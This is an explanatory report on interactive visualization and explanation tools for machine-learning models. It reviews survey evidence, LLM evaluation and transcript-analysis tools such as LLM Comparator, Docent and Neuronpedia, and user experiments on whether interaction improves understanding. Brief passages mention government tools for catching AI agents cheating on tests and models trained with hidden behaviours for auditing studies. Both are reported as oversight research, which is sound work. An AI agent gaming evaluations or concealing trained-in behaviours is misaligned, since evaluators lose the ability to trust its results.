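| Made within the tool | 60.3% |
| Made outside the tool, for example by writing code | 12.5% |
| Only suggested | 12.0% |
| None | 15.2% |

So more than a quarter of the papers reported no actual change. In the 118 papers that dealt only with developing models, the most common change was to hyperparameters (39 cases), the settings a developer fixes before training. Feature changes (28), record selection (25) and data edits (20) came next. Of these papers, 95 showed users how a finished model performed, but only 33 showed how its data was prepared. Xing and colleagues consider this an imbalance, because bad data causes many failures.

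The survey concludes that it gives "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of visual analytics in machine learning, but its method can't show this. It counts the changes that tool designers chose to report, without measuring whether those changes improved the models or whether developers would have made them without the tools.

In the survey, the share of papers that dealt only with developing models fell from about 80% in 2016–18 to about 50% in 2022–25. Newer tools more often help people use a finished model, and many of them are for language models. Most of the tools described above belong to the earlier period, but some of that work is still in use. Microsoft built Gamut's models with InterpretML, an open-source library, or with a package called PyGam, so analysts can train similar models without the prototype. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis*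 (2025) still listed the What-If Tool as one of the two tools most closely related to its own. It described the What-If Tool as flexible but noted that connecting it to a model requires programming skills. Google had hoped that journalists and activists would use the What-If Tool too, but found that most users had some machine-learning experience.

### What tool papers can establish

*Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) examines the evidence in 52 papers about tools for inspecting models interactively, including the papers on RuleMatrix and the What-If Tool. A single paper could offer several kinds of evidence.

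| Evidence | Papers |
|---|---|
| Case study or worked example | 52 |
| Users' opinions | 34 |
| Effect of a change on the model | 19 |
| Measured performance of users | 8 |

The case studies usually involved a few experts, and in some papers the same experts helped design the tool and judge it. In three papers the experts were the authors. Many papers also used famous public datasets and reported success when the tool showed a pattern researchers already knew about. A designer who knows the pattern can unintentionally build a tool that is good at revealing that one pattern.

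Subramonyam and Hullman call a successful case study an existence proof, because it shows that a tool can help at least once. To show that the tool helps on average, researchers would need many more cases and a comparison with what experts do without it. Researchers also rarely report how long they searched for a good example, and three successes are much stronger evidence if they came from three attempts than from a hundred.

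Some case studies are still stronger evidence than others. The researcher with the flat curve found a bug in the code, so we don't have to rely on their opinion that the tool was useful. When an expert says a display confirmed what they already suspected, the evidence is much weaker, because the expert and the display could both be wrong. But even in the first case, we don't know how many other users saw a flat curve and didn't suspect a problem, or whether a colleague with a ten-line script would have found the bug just as quickly.

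## Do the same methods work for large language models?

A large language model takes text, called a prompt, and writes text in response. When it works as an agent, it also takes actions, such as running a command or opening a file, and reads the results before deciding what to do next. A transcript records these steps and can be as long as several novels, so nobody can read a thousand of them. *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), by Transluce, a research lab that makes software for this problem, treats developing an agent as a complex data analysis problem.

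### Runs as records

Suppose the lender uses an agent to check applicants' incomes and write letters to them. Each run of the agent can be a row in a table. These runs are invented, like the loans.

| Run | Task | Prompt | Steps | Words | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check income | Short | 7 | 60 | 90 | None |
| 2 | Check income | Detailed | 9 | 85 | 95 | None |
| 3 | Check income | Short | 40 | 0 | 0 | Timed out |
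| 4 | Write letter | Short | 4 | 180 | 40 | Invented fact |
| 5 | Write letter | Short | 5 | 210 | 35 | Invented fact |
| 6 | Write letter | Detailed | 6 | 390 | 90 | None |

This is mixed data, so the lender can explore it the same way as the loans. Brushing the short prompts highlights four runs, three of which went wrong. Filtering to letters with short prompts leaves two runs, both with invented facts. In a linked chart of steps, the run that timed out is far from the others. Six runs are too few to establish any of these patterns, but with 2,000 runs the lender could compare error rates between subgroups, as with the loan model.

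Editing an input and rerunning the model is less informative for a language model than for the loan model, which always gives the same record the same score. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If the agent fails in three of ten runs with one prompt and in one of ten with another, the difference could easily be due to chance. The lender therefore needs to run each prompt repeatedly and test whether the difference is statistically significant. Text also has no equivalent of moving age from 20 to 70 while everything else stays fixed, because changing one word can alter the meaning of the whole prompt.

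### When a model assigns the labels

Software can record the task, the prompt type, the number of steps and the word count, but identifying the kind of error requires reading the output. People can do this for a few dozen runs. For thousands, developers often use another language model, and its labeling mistakes then look like the agent's behavior.

Suppose the agent writes 1,000 letters from short prompts and 1,000 from detailed prompts, and 20% of the letters in each group contain an invented fact. The labelling model flags all of these, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the correct letters from short prompts and 20% of those from detailed prompts, perhaps because the latter are longer and contain more statements it could misjudge.

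| Prompt | Letters | Real errors | Wrongly flagged | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 240 (24%) |
| Detailed | 1,000 | 200 | 160 | 360 (36%) |

The lender would conclude that detailed prompts cause more errors. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in ten million samples, so it would pass any of the statistical corrections described earlier. Testing it on new letters wouldn't expose the problem either, because the labelling model would make the same mistakes.

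The lender can correct for this if people also label a random sample of the letters. If s is the share of real errors that the model flags, f is the share of correct letters that it flags, and q is the share of all letters that it flags, the true error rate is

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

For detailed prompts, this gives (0.36 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 20%, which is correct. But the lender has to estimate f separately for each type of prompt. Using the average, 12.5%, for both types would give error rates of 13% and 27% and slightly widen the false gap.

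### Comparing the answers of two models

LLM Comparator, a free tool from Google, helps developers compare a new language model with an older one. As Kahng, Tenney and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Comparator*, explain, the comparison starts before anyone opens the tool:

1. Both models answer the same prompts, typically a few hundred to a few thousand.
2. A third model, the judge, reads each pair of answers, rates which is better on a seven-point scale and gives a reason.
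3. The judge repeats this several times, with the answers in the opposite order half the time, because the order affects its ratings.
4. Software converts the ratings to numbers between −1.5 and 1.5 and averages them for each prompt.

The user then sees a table with one prompt per row, the two answers side by side, the average score and a summary of the judge's reasons. Charts next to the table show the scores, how often each model wins in each category of prompt, and the most common reasons. Clicking a category such as "coding" filters the table and updates the other charts. The user can also write a short formula, for example to count words or detect bulleted lists, and the tool adds the result as a new column. The tool draws bar charts for categorical columns and histograms for numerical ones.

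The category chart shows 95% confidence intervals and highlights significant differences. This helps with small categories, but a user who looks through many of them still faces the multiple comparisons problem.

Swapping the order of the answers and averaging the ratings removes some of the judge's errors, but not a preference that affects every rating, such as one for long answers. The list of common reasons adds errors, because one language model summarizes the judge's reasons and another generates themes for them. Software then assigns each reason to the themes that are close to it in an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. These distances reflect wording as well as meaning, so "provides more creative text" and "provides more detailed text" could be assigned to the same theme. To reduce this problem, the software rewrites each reason in three ways and averages the results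 before assigning themes.

Kahng and colleagues checked the assignments against those of a slower and more accurate model, which had agreed with people on 91% of 800 examples. They measured the overlap as the number of assignments made by both methods divided by the number made by either. The overlap was 0.63 for their method, compared with 0.43 and 0.19 for two standard clustering methods. If each method made 100 assignments, an overlap of 0.63 would mean about 77 were the same. The ten themes covered 43% of the reasons on average, so a user who reads only the themes can miss more than half of the judge's reasons.

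### Tracing an answer back to the prompt

Google's Language Interpretability Tool is closer to the What-If Tool. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (2020) describes an interface where users can examine a single example or a whole dataset, create changed versions of an example, and test the model on them. Google has since renamed it the Learning Interpretability Tool. In the version shown in Google's *Prompt debugging with LIT*, the user edits a prompt, and a salience display shades each part of the prompt by its estimated influence on the answer.

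The user can select part of an answer and choose whether to shade single words, sentences or paragraphs. If a letter from the lender's agent contained an invented fact, for example, the shading might fall on a sample letter in the prompt. The shading is only an estimate, so the lender should delete the sample and run the prompt several more times to see whether the error becomes less common.

### Searching agent transcripts

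Transluce's tool, Docent, is made for long agent transcripts. The user asks a question in ordinary language, and a coding agent turns it into an analysis plan, which combines database queries with "reading steps" carried out by a language model. One example in Transluce's *Analysis Plans* goes like this:

1. A query selects 100 transcripts.
2. A language model reads each transcript separately and summarizes any mistakes.
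3. Another query gathers the 100 summaries.
4. A language model reads them all and sorts them into five to ten categories.

The user sees each step's inputs, instructions and results, and can require approval before a reading step runs. If the results table includes transcript IDs, clicking one opens the transcript, so the user can check a label against the text. People can also add their own labels and use them to measure the language model's accuracy.

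Docent offers less direct control than the older tools. Its results tables don't sort or filter in place, so users who want a different order have to ask the coding agent to change the query. In the documentation for an earlier way of searching and clustering transcripts, Transluce now recommends analysis plans instead. Liu and Heer found that an extra half-second of delay made people explore less, and asking an agent to rewrite a query surely takes longer. However, the agent can have every transcript read, which brushing can't do.

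Transluce warns that a language model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even if there isn't a real one. It recommends using such comparisons only to suggest hypotheses. To test whether one agent spends less time exploring files, for example, the user should have the model measure this in each transcript separately and then look at the resulting chart.

Transluce used Docent to investigate why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. According to a page of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, the newer model ran out of time in 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for the older one, and Transluce attributed the drop to these time-outs. This explanation is plausible, and time-outs are much easier to label reliably than mistakes in reasoning. But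 a model may also run out of time because it is stuck on a task it can't solve. Giving both models more time would show how much of the gap remains.

Government testers use similar methods. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation describes tools it built to find and fix cases of agents cheating on its tests. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* presents the UK AI Security Institute's open-source tool as a way to learn why agents fail as well as how often.

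### Browsing what happens inside a model

Other tools display a model's internal activity. A language model contains a huge number of neurons, small units that each produce a number as the model processes text. Researchers often train a second model to break this activity into "features", patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept, such as cats or legal language. These features are internal to the model, unlike the loan model's input features.

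Neuronpedia is a website for browsing such patterns. Users can search more than 50 million of them by description, or enter text and see which ones respond to it most strongly. They can also "steer" a model by strengthening or weakening a pattern and see how the output changes.

An attribution graph shows how internal features may have led to a particular answer. On Neuronpedia, users can enter a prompt and generate a graph in a few seconds. The nodes represent words in the prompt, internal features and possible outputs, and the links represent estimated influence. In a common example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph links "Dallas" to features for Texas, which link to "Austin".

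Even after the software removes the less important nodes, a graph can take hours to understand. The viewer in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, a software package for creating the graphs, therefore lets users pin the nodes that interest them, group nodes together, and write their own labels. Two people could group the same nodes differently and reach different explanations. Users can test an explanation by steering the model. If the Texas features contribute to the answer "Austin", weakening them should make that answer less likely. Even a correct graph is incomplete, and Anthropic (2025), which released the software, says the graphs only "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took.

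Language models often write the descriptions of features and neurons too, so these descriptions can mislead users in the same way as error labels. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that makes a model more likely to write "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description covers the text that activates the neuron and doesn't mention John, so a user searching the descriptions for that name would miss the neuron.

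Browsers mostly display features from a second model because researchers thought single neurons mixed too many unrelated concepts to be readable. But in October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. In November, Shone and Dunlap, working with Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If these findings hold widely, browsers could show the model's own neurons and avoid the errors of a second model. Cammarata's company, Goodfire, published a neuron atlas in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026).

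Readable neurons could still be too numerous to display. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

### Do people learn more with these tools?

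Kahng and colleagues watched six Google employees use LLM Comparator on their own recent evaluations, in sessions of about 45 minutes, and surveyed 26 regular users. They did not run a direct test, which would give some people a tool and others only the plain outputs, then count the true and false statements each group made about the model.

Some of the six participants made discoveries they could check. One noticed a category with an unusually high win rate, saw that the judge's reasons were about conciseness, and added a word count. The count revealed several irrelevant answers of only one or two words. Another hid the scores and tried to predict them before looking, which is a simple way to test the judge.

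In the survey, 18 of the 26 users said they often spent time reading individual prompts and answers, and 20 of the 24 who answered the question found LLM Comparator helpful for telling two models apart with confidence. These people had chosen to use the tool repeatedly, so they were likely to be satisfied with it. The survey measured their confidence without checking whether they were right, and the study had no comparison group.

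To score people's statements about a model, researchers need to know in advance which ones are true. They can train a hidden behaviour into the model, much as Zgraggen and colleagues put known relationships into invented tables. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons help an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in such models (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). But a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, so this is evidence that neurons contain useful clues, and only indirect evidence that a person would find more with a browser.

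A study could use the same models to test people with and without a browser. For a fair comparison, the people without one should still be able to question the model and ask an agent to search its outputs, since they could do both in ordinary work.

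## Do interactive tools improve understanding of a model?

Researchers have tested whether interactive explanations help people understand simpler models, such as those used to assess loan or university applications. They gave some people an explanation whose inputs or settings they could change, gave others a static one, and then asked everyone the same questions about the model. Interaction helped in some experiments but had no measured benefit in others, partly because the experiments compared different things.

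### How researchers test understanding

Cheng and colleagues used three kinds of quiz questions to measure understanding as they define it. Their model evaluated university applicants, but the same kinds of questions work for the four-row loan model.

| Kind of question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | What label does a salaried renter get? | Will repay |
| Choose the change that would alter the output | What would flip a self-employed renter's label: owning a home or earning 10,000 more? | Owning a home |
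| Judge an attribute whose name is hidden | What happens to the score if attribute X changes from P to Q? | It falls (X is home, P is rent and Q is own) |

Hiding attributes' names keeps people from answering with what they already believe. Almost anyone would guess that better grades help a university applicant, so a correct answer about grades is weak evidence that the person understands the model. Cheng and colleagues gave three attributes labels such as "Unnamed Attribute 1" and asked, for example, how raising one from 40 to 70 would affect an applicant's chances.

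People who know nothing about the model can also score well on prediction questions. The four-row model predicts repayment for 160 of the 200 applicants, so a person who always answers "will repay" would be right 80% of the time. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by testing people on equal numbers of high and low earners. They also tested everyone before showing any explanations, to see how well people did by intuition alone.

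Asking people how well they understand a model is much easier than testing them, but it can't replace a quiz. Cheng and colleagues had participants rate the statement "I understand the admission algorithm" from 1 to 7. Participants with more technical experience gave higher ratings but didn't answer more quiz questions correctly. Those with a bachelor's degree answered about one more question correctly but didn't give higher ratings. Other researchers measure satisfaction by asking people to rate statements about the explanation, which can't replace a quiz either.

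### The university admissions experiment

Cheng and colleagues invented 100 applicants whose attributes matched a public university's statistics. Two of the researchers sorted the applicants into strong reject, weak reject, weak accept and strong accept. The team then trained a linear model on those decisions. The model multiplies each attribute by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into one of the four decisions.

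They recruited 202 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and dropped three who failed an attention check. The remaining 199 had been randomly assigned to five groups. A control group saw only a list of the attributes that the model considers. The other four saw applicants' profiles with the model's decisions, in a 2×2 design:

- **Static or interactive.** People with a static display browsed a fixed set of profiles. People with an interactive one could change any attribute and watch the decision update.
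- **Inner workings hidden or shown.** Half of the displays added a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision.

Everybody answered 12 questions and earned a bonus for correct answers. The averages below are calculated from the paper's regression results.

| Display | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-reported understanding (1–7) | Minutes spent | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
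| List of attributes only | 4.63 | 4.70 | 4.8 | 4.46 |
| Static, workings hidden | 5.18 | 4.98 | 5.9 | 4.48 |
| Static, workings shown | 5.97 | 5.00 | 7.5 | 4.70 |
| Interactive, workings hidden | 6.94 | 5.34 | 10.0 | 4.70 |
| Interactive, workings shown | 7.50 | 5.39 | 11.9 | 4.51 |

The paper reports that interaction added 2.06 correct answers, but this figure is probably too high. The regression behind it has a baseline score of 4.88, which lies between the scores of the control group (4.63) and the group given a static display with hidden workings (5.18). The calculation therefore appears to have pooled those two groups, which would mean that it partly compared interaction with having no explanation at all. Compared with the matching static display, interaction added 1.76 correct answers when the workings were hidden and 1.53 when they were shown. Both gains are more than three times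 their approximate standard error, so the main finding still holds.

The correction weakens the finding about inner workings more. The paper reports that showing them added 1.09 correct answers, but the matched comparisons give gains of 0.79 for static displays and 0.56 for interactive ones. By a rough calculation, neither gain is statistically significant alone, and the two combined are barely significant. The paper also says that all four displays significantly beat the control, but its own table shows no significant gain for the static display with hidden workings. People using that display browsed 20 example applicants and learned little more than the control group, who read a list of attributes.

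People with an interactive display took about four minutes longer than those with the matching static one. Some of the interactive group's advantage may come from this extra time, in which case people might do almost as well with a static display if they spent longer on it.

It's also unclear how much of the score reflects what people had learned. Cheng and colleagues write that people spent the time using the displays to answer the quiz. If people could still use the display during the quiz, those with an interactive one could have entered an applicant from a question and copied the model's decision. They averaged about 7 out of 12, which suggests that few did this consistently.

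Mindlin and colleagues criticize the experiment for not measuring people's intuition first, and conclude that the explanations may not have caused the improvement. This objection is weak because Cheng and colleagues assigned people to displays at random, so the groups should have had similar intuitions on average. Measuring intuition beforehand would mainly have made the comparison more precise.

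A more important limit of this experiment is that its model was linear. Changing an attribute by a given amount always changes a linear model's total by the same amount, so people can learn the model by changing one attribute at a time. In the four-row loan model, by contrast, self-employment matters much more for renters than for owners, so someone who tried changing it for a single applicant would get the wrong idea about half of the others. Interactive displays might be even more useful for such a model, because people can try combinations, or they might give people false confidence, but this experiment didn't test a model of this kind.

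None of the displays changed how much people trusted the model. Some participants commented that they were uneasy about a machine making the final decision, or that they would want to argue their case to a person. A few distrusted the model because of its "mystery variables", the attributes with hidden names. Understanding a model better can also give people good reasons to trust it less.

### The same kind of examples with more control

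Cheng and colleagues' interactive displays gave people both more control and more information. People with a static display saw the decisions for a fixed set of applicants, while those with an interactive display could get a decision for any applicant they chose. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tried to test the effect of control alone in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*.

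The researchers generated 10,000 records with five numerical attributes, called A to E, and a yes-or-no outcome called F. A, B and C affected the outcome, while D and E were related to each other but had no effect on it. Because every name was hidden, participants had no prior beliefs to rely on. The researchers trained a random forest on these records and explained its predictions with counterfactuals.

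The 64 participants were students of technical subjects in Karlsruhe, nearly half of them in computer science. They had half an hour to work out how the attributes were related. Each could choose among ten records and, as often as they liked, ask for ten counterfactuals for the chosen record. A slider for each attribute controlled how readily the software would change that attribute, and the lowest setting ruled out changing it at all. The three groups differed in who controlled the sliders:

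- **Fixed settings.** The sliders stayed in the middle.
- **Random settings.** The software moved the sliders at random before each request.
- **Own settings.** The participants moved the sliders themselves.

Afterwards, participants said which attributes affected the outcome, predicted the outcome for three new records, and, for two more records, chose the change most likely to flip the prediction.

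| Measure (average) | Fixed settings | Random settings | Own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-reported understanding (1–7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

The groups did not differ significantly in objective understanding or satisfaction. Kölmel and colleagues had predicted that random settings would produce the best understanding, because people would see varied examples without having to operate the sliders. People who chose their own settings rated their understanding significantly lower, and the task as more demanding, than those with fixed settings. They were also more frustrated than either of the other groups.

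Participants who could choose their own settings selected records and requested examples about twice as often as those with fixed settings, and on average they ruled out changes to a third of the attributes. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that these participants were trying to simplify the task, and that operating the tool took effort away from studying the model.

The experiment had only about 21 people per group, so it could have missed a small benefit. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, puts the effect of controlling the sliders, compared with fixed settings, between 1.2 points worse and 0.6 points better. The upper end is 6% of the maximum score, while Cheng and colleagues found gains of 13% to 15% of their maximum. Kölmel and colleagues' result is therefore hard to reconcile with a benefit of that size from this kind of control.

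But the task may have been too easy to show much of a difference. It had only five attributes, and participants averaged more than 7 points out of 10, when guessing would probably have earned between 4 and 5. Kölmel and colleagues call the setting "under-complex". Steering the examples might help people more with a table of 30 attributes, where they couldn't look at everything.

Even the group with fixed settings could switch between records and generate new examples, which is much of what an interactive tool offers. The experiment therefore compares less interaction with more, and provides little evidence on how either compares with a static explanation such as a printed page.

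### Did earlier gains come from extra information?

Kölmel and colleagues propose that some of the benefits earlier studies attributed to interaction came from extra information in the interactive displays. If so, extra information should help even without extra control, and interaction should no longer help when people with and without it get the same information. Four other experiments provide evidence on this.

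Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, varied how many counterfactuals people saw. They invented a freelance designer whose loan application a model had rejected, and showed people in Paris what would have changed the prediction. One group saw a single counterfactual, a second saw 23, and a third saw the same 23 with tools for comparing them, such as a feasibility rating for each change and filters for the most common or most varied changes. Bove's doctoral thesis, *Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique* (2023), gives the details and analyses data from 109 of the 112 participants.

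On seven questions that all three groups could answer, people with one counterfactual averaged 4.16 correct answers, people with 23 averaged 5.14, and people with 23 and the comparison tools averaged 5.0. Both groups with 23 counterfactuals did significantly better than the group with one. On the full list of 14 questions, which only made sense for people with several counterfactuals, the comparison tools made no significant difference (9.66 with them and 9.78 without).

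So more examples helped but more controls didn't, as expected from Kölmel and colleagues' proposal. However, the seven questions were about a counterfactual that everyone saw, so the answers didn't come from the other 22 counterfactuals. Seeing those may have helped people understand what a counterfactual is. Someone who sees only "a shorter loan would have been approved" might take it as the one reason for the rejection, which is less likely after seeing 23 alternatives.

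Zhou, Sheng and Howley (2020), in *Assessing Post-hoc Explainability of the BKT Algorithm*, kept the content of their explanations roughly equal. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, or BKT, is a method that teaching software uses to estimate whether a student has mastered a skill. Let K be the current probability that the student knows the skill, S the probability of a slip by a student who knows it, G the probability of a lucky guess by one who doesn't, and T the probability of learning the skill from one exercise. After a correct answer, the software first calculates

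K′ = K(1 − S) / (K(1 − S) + (1 − K)G)

and then allows for learning:

new K = K′ + (1 − K′)T

If K is 0.4, S is 0.1, G is 0.2 and T is 0.1, a correct answer raises the estimate to 0.75 in the first step and 0.775 in the second.

Zhou and colleagues explained this method with a picture of vials of liquid, one vial for each probability. In the interactive version, people could make an imaginary student answer correctly or incorrectly and watch the levels change. The static version replaced the interactive parts with a few sentences about the same ideas. The researchers recruited 117 people online and analysed results from 88, 40 who used the interactive version and 48 who used the static one. Everyone took a probability test beforehand and a test about BKT afterwards. Zhou and colleagues measured learning as the difference between a person's score on the BKT test and the score predicted from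 their probability test.

Based on the group averages in the paper, people with the static version did about 5 percentage points better than those with the interactive one, but the difference was not statistically significant. It became significant only in a second analysis that also accounted for education and split people into ten groups, some with only four or five members. Zhou and colleagues attribute the most extreme group results to the small sample. This is weak evidence that interaction did harm, but it is consistent with the idea that interaction adds little when a static explanation gives the same information.

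The car insurance experiment in Bove's thesis fits the proposal less well. Participants saw how much each attribute of an invented customer, such as the model of her car, raised or lowered her premium. Some could also sort the attributes and look up what the premium would have been with other values, so they had more information as well as more controls. The 40 people with these features averaged 14.68 correct answers out of 22, and the 40 without them averaged 15.13, which was not a significant difference.

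This suggests that extra information helps only if it is relevant to the questions. Most quiz questions were about which attributes affected the premium, whether each raised or lowered it, and whether the effects would be the same for another customer. The basic display already showed the answers to many of these. Knowing the premium for a different car would have been more useful if people had had to predict prices.

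The best evidence against the proposal comes from Mindlin and colleagues. Their interactive group did better than their static group, even though the static group received all the explanations in a single report and the interactive group saw only the ones they asked for. If information were all that mattered, the static group should have done at least as well.

Their model used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The experiment had three phases:

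1. Participants predicted the incomes of ten people without help.
2. In each of ten rounds, they guessed the model's prediction for a person, saw the real prediction with explanations, and then predicted the output for a slightly altered version of that person.
3. They predicted what the model would say about the ten people from the first phase, again without help.

In the second phase, the interactive group chose from a list of prepared questions, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one attribute changed. The answers appeared in a chat window. The static group read the answers to the same questions in the report.

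The groups had similar scores in the first phase, but the interactive group did significantly better in the last phase. Based on the published test statistic, a randomly chosen person from the interactive group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the static group about 65% of the time. The paper gives a p-value of 0.004, which seems to be for a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.007, which is still significant.

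Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. They excluded people who were too fast, failed attention checks, didn't finish, or justified their final predictions with "work-life balance", a random attribute that the explanations had described as the least important. People who gave that justification had missed something the explanations taught, so the last rule removed some of the people who had understood least. The comparison would be biased if more of them came from one group than the other. The similar scores in the first phase are only partly reassuring, because we can't tell from them who would have learned from the explanations.

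The experiment also doesn't show that choosing the questions helped. People in the static group were given a long report in every round and may have skimmed it. They might have learned just as much if the software had shown them one explanation at a time in a sensible order.

Within the interactive group, people who asked more questions about single attributes tended to understand the model better, with a correlation of 0.51. This may be because those questions are informative, or because more motivated people ask more questions.

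Most of the attributes in this experiment were deliberately categorical. In an earlier trial with 80 computer science students, Mindlin and colleagues had used medical records that contained only numbers. The students struggled to remember what they had learned, especially because the thresholds at which a prediction changed varied from patient to patient. People may therefore learn more easily from explanations how a model treats job or home than how it treats age or income, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

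| Experiment | What the groups had | People analysed | Measure of understanding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Applicant profiles they could or couldn't change | 199 | 12 questions | Interaction added 1.5 to 1.8 correct answers |
| Kölmel and colleagues | Fixed, random or own settings for counterfactuals | 64 | Test with 10 points | No significant difference |
| Bove and colleagues | One counterfactual, 23, or 23 with comparison tools | 109 | 7 shared questions, 14 in all | More examples added about 1 correct answer; the tools added none |
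| Bove, car insurance | Explanations with or without sorting and "what if" prices | 80 | 22 questions | No significant difference |
| Zhou and colleagues | Interactive or static lesson on BKT | 88 | Test score compared with the score expected | No significant difference |
| Mindlin and colleagues | Explanations chosen one by one or all in a report | 107 | Predictions for 10 people | Choosing led to better scores |

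Extra information probably explains part of Cheng and colleagues' result, since their static groups couldn't see what would happen to an applicant whose grades changed. It can't explain Mindlin and colleagues' result. More information also doesn't always help. In Kölmel and colleagues' experiment, everybody could request as many sets of counterfactuals as they wanted. Judging by the averages, people with fixed settings requested roughly 30 sets each, compared with more than 70 in the other groups. Their sets were probably also more alike, because the settings never changed. They still scored just as well as the other groups, perhaps because 30 sets were enough for such a simple model.

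In a better test, the lender would let one group query the loan model freely and show each person in a second group a recording of one of those sessions. Each viewer would see the same applicants and predictions as the person recorded, for the same length of time, but would not have chosen them. If both groups understood the model equally well, the lender could record one good session and show it to everyone.

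### Why feeling informed isn't the same as understanding

Self-reports and test scores came apart in most of these experiments, and not always in the same direction.

In the admissions experiment, showing the model's inner workings raised scores somewhat but had no significant effect on how well people thought they understood. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart made people aware of how complicated the model was. In the dialogue experiment, the interactive group predicted the model better but didn't report better understanding or more confidence in their final predictions. In the insurance experiment, the exploration controls raised satisfaction from 4.11 to 4.53 on a six-point scale but did not improve understanding. The abstract of Bove's thesis says exploration improved the "intelligibility" of the explanations, but Bove counts satisfaction as part of intelligibility.

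People also misjudged which explanations were useful. The participants who understood Mindlin and colleagues' model best had mostly asked what would happen if a single attribute changed. Yet both they and the participants who understood it least rated that kind of question least useful. A designer who kept only the highest-rated explanations might remove the one that helped most.

Kölmel and colleagues found that people with the least control felt they understood the most. They attribute this to the "illusion of explanatory depth", the tendency to overestimate how well one understands a complex system until one has to explain it. They cite a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues, who found the illusion among laypeople using explanations of AI. Kölmel and colleagues say that showing people less information about a system can make the illusion worse.

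The wording of the question may be a simpler explanation for the lower ratings. Participants rated the statement "I understand how the application's algorithm works". The quiz covered only the model, but the application also included the program that generated the counterfactuals. People who had to operate the sliders had more to understand, so they may have been right to rate their understanding lower.

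Satisfaction can also mislead because small changes in the analysis can alter the conclusion. Bove and colleagues report in their abstract that seeing several counterfactuals instead of one improved both satisfaction and understanding. In the thesis, the 23 counterfactuals alone raised satisfaction only from 2.1 to 2.5, which was not significant. Satisfaction was significantly higher, at 2.9, only when people also had the comparison tools, which did not improve their understanding scores.

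This matters for the wider literature, where many studies rely on what users say. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (Bertrand, Viard and colleagues, 2023) reviews 48 studies of interactive explanations. It sorts the techniques into those that let people select information, change the explanation's inputs or settings, or hold a dialogue with the system. The review found that interactive explanations made systems seem more useful and improved the joint performance of people and AI, but took more time. Results on mental effort and overconfidence conflicted, and the review notes that researchers have rarely measured learning.

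Better joint performance doesn't show that people understood the model better. If the lender's model is more accurate than its loan officers, the officers can improve their results by accepting more of its predictions without understanding any of them.

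## Does better understanding lead to better decisions?

Understanding a model could help a loan officer follow its advice when it is right, reject its advice when it is wrong, or find faults for a developer to fix. These outcomes need separate measurements because a tool can improve one and harm another. For instance, a display that makes people trust a model more may help them follow good advice but make them worse at rejecting bad advice.

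The four-row loan model shows why better understanding may not improve decisions. It predicts default for all 40 self-employed renters and is wrong about 12 of them. An officer can memorize the four rows and still not know which 12, because the model gives all 40 the same prediction. To tell them apart, the officer needs information the model doesn't use, such as that one applicant has just signed a five-year contract. Decision researchers call this the broken leg problem, after a story about a model that predicts very well whether people will go to the cinema each week. Anyone who knows that a person has just broken a leg should ignore the model's prediction for that person.

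An officer who overrules the model also has to be right more often than not. The model is correct for 166 of the 200 applicants. If the officer overrules 8 wrong predictions and 12 correct ones, the number of correct decisions falls to 162.

Finding a fault takes outside knowledge too, such as knowing that asthma is dangerous in the pneumonia example.

### Seeing the formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The first had 1,250 participants. Everyone saw eight features of each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. The model used either two or all eight of them, and its formula was either visible or hidden, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model. The researchers made the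 two-feature and eight-feature models give the same predictions for all but one of the apartments, so that differences between the groups would come from how the model was presented.

People in the four model groups first saw ten practice apartments with their real prices. They then guessed what the model would predict for a new apartment, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The table shows averages for ten ordinary apartments.

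| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and model's | Error in estimating the real price |
|---|---|---|---|
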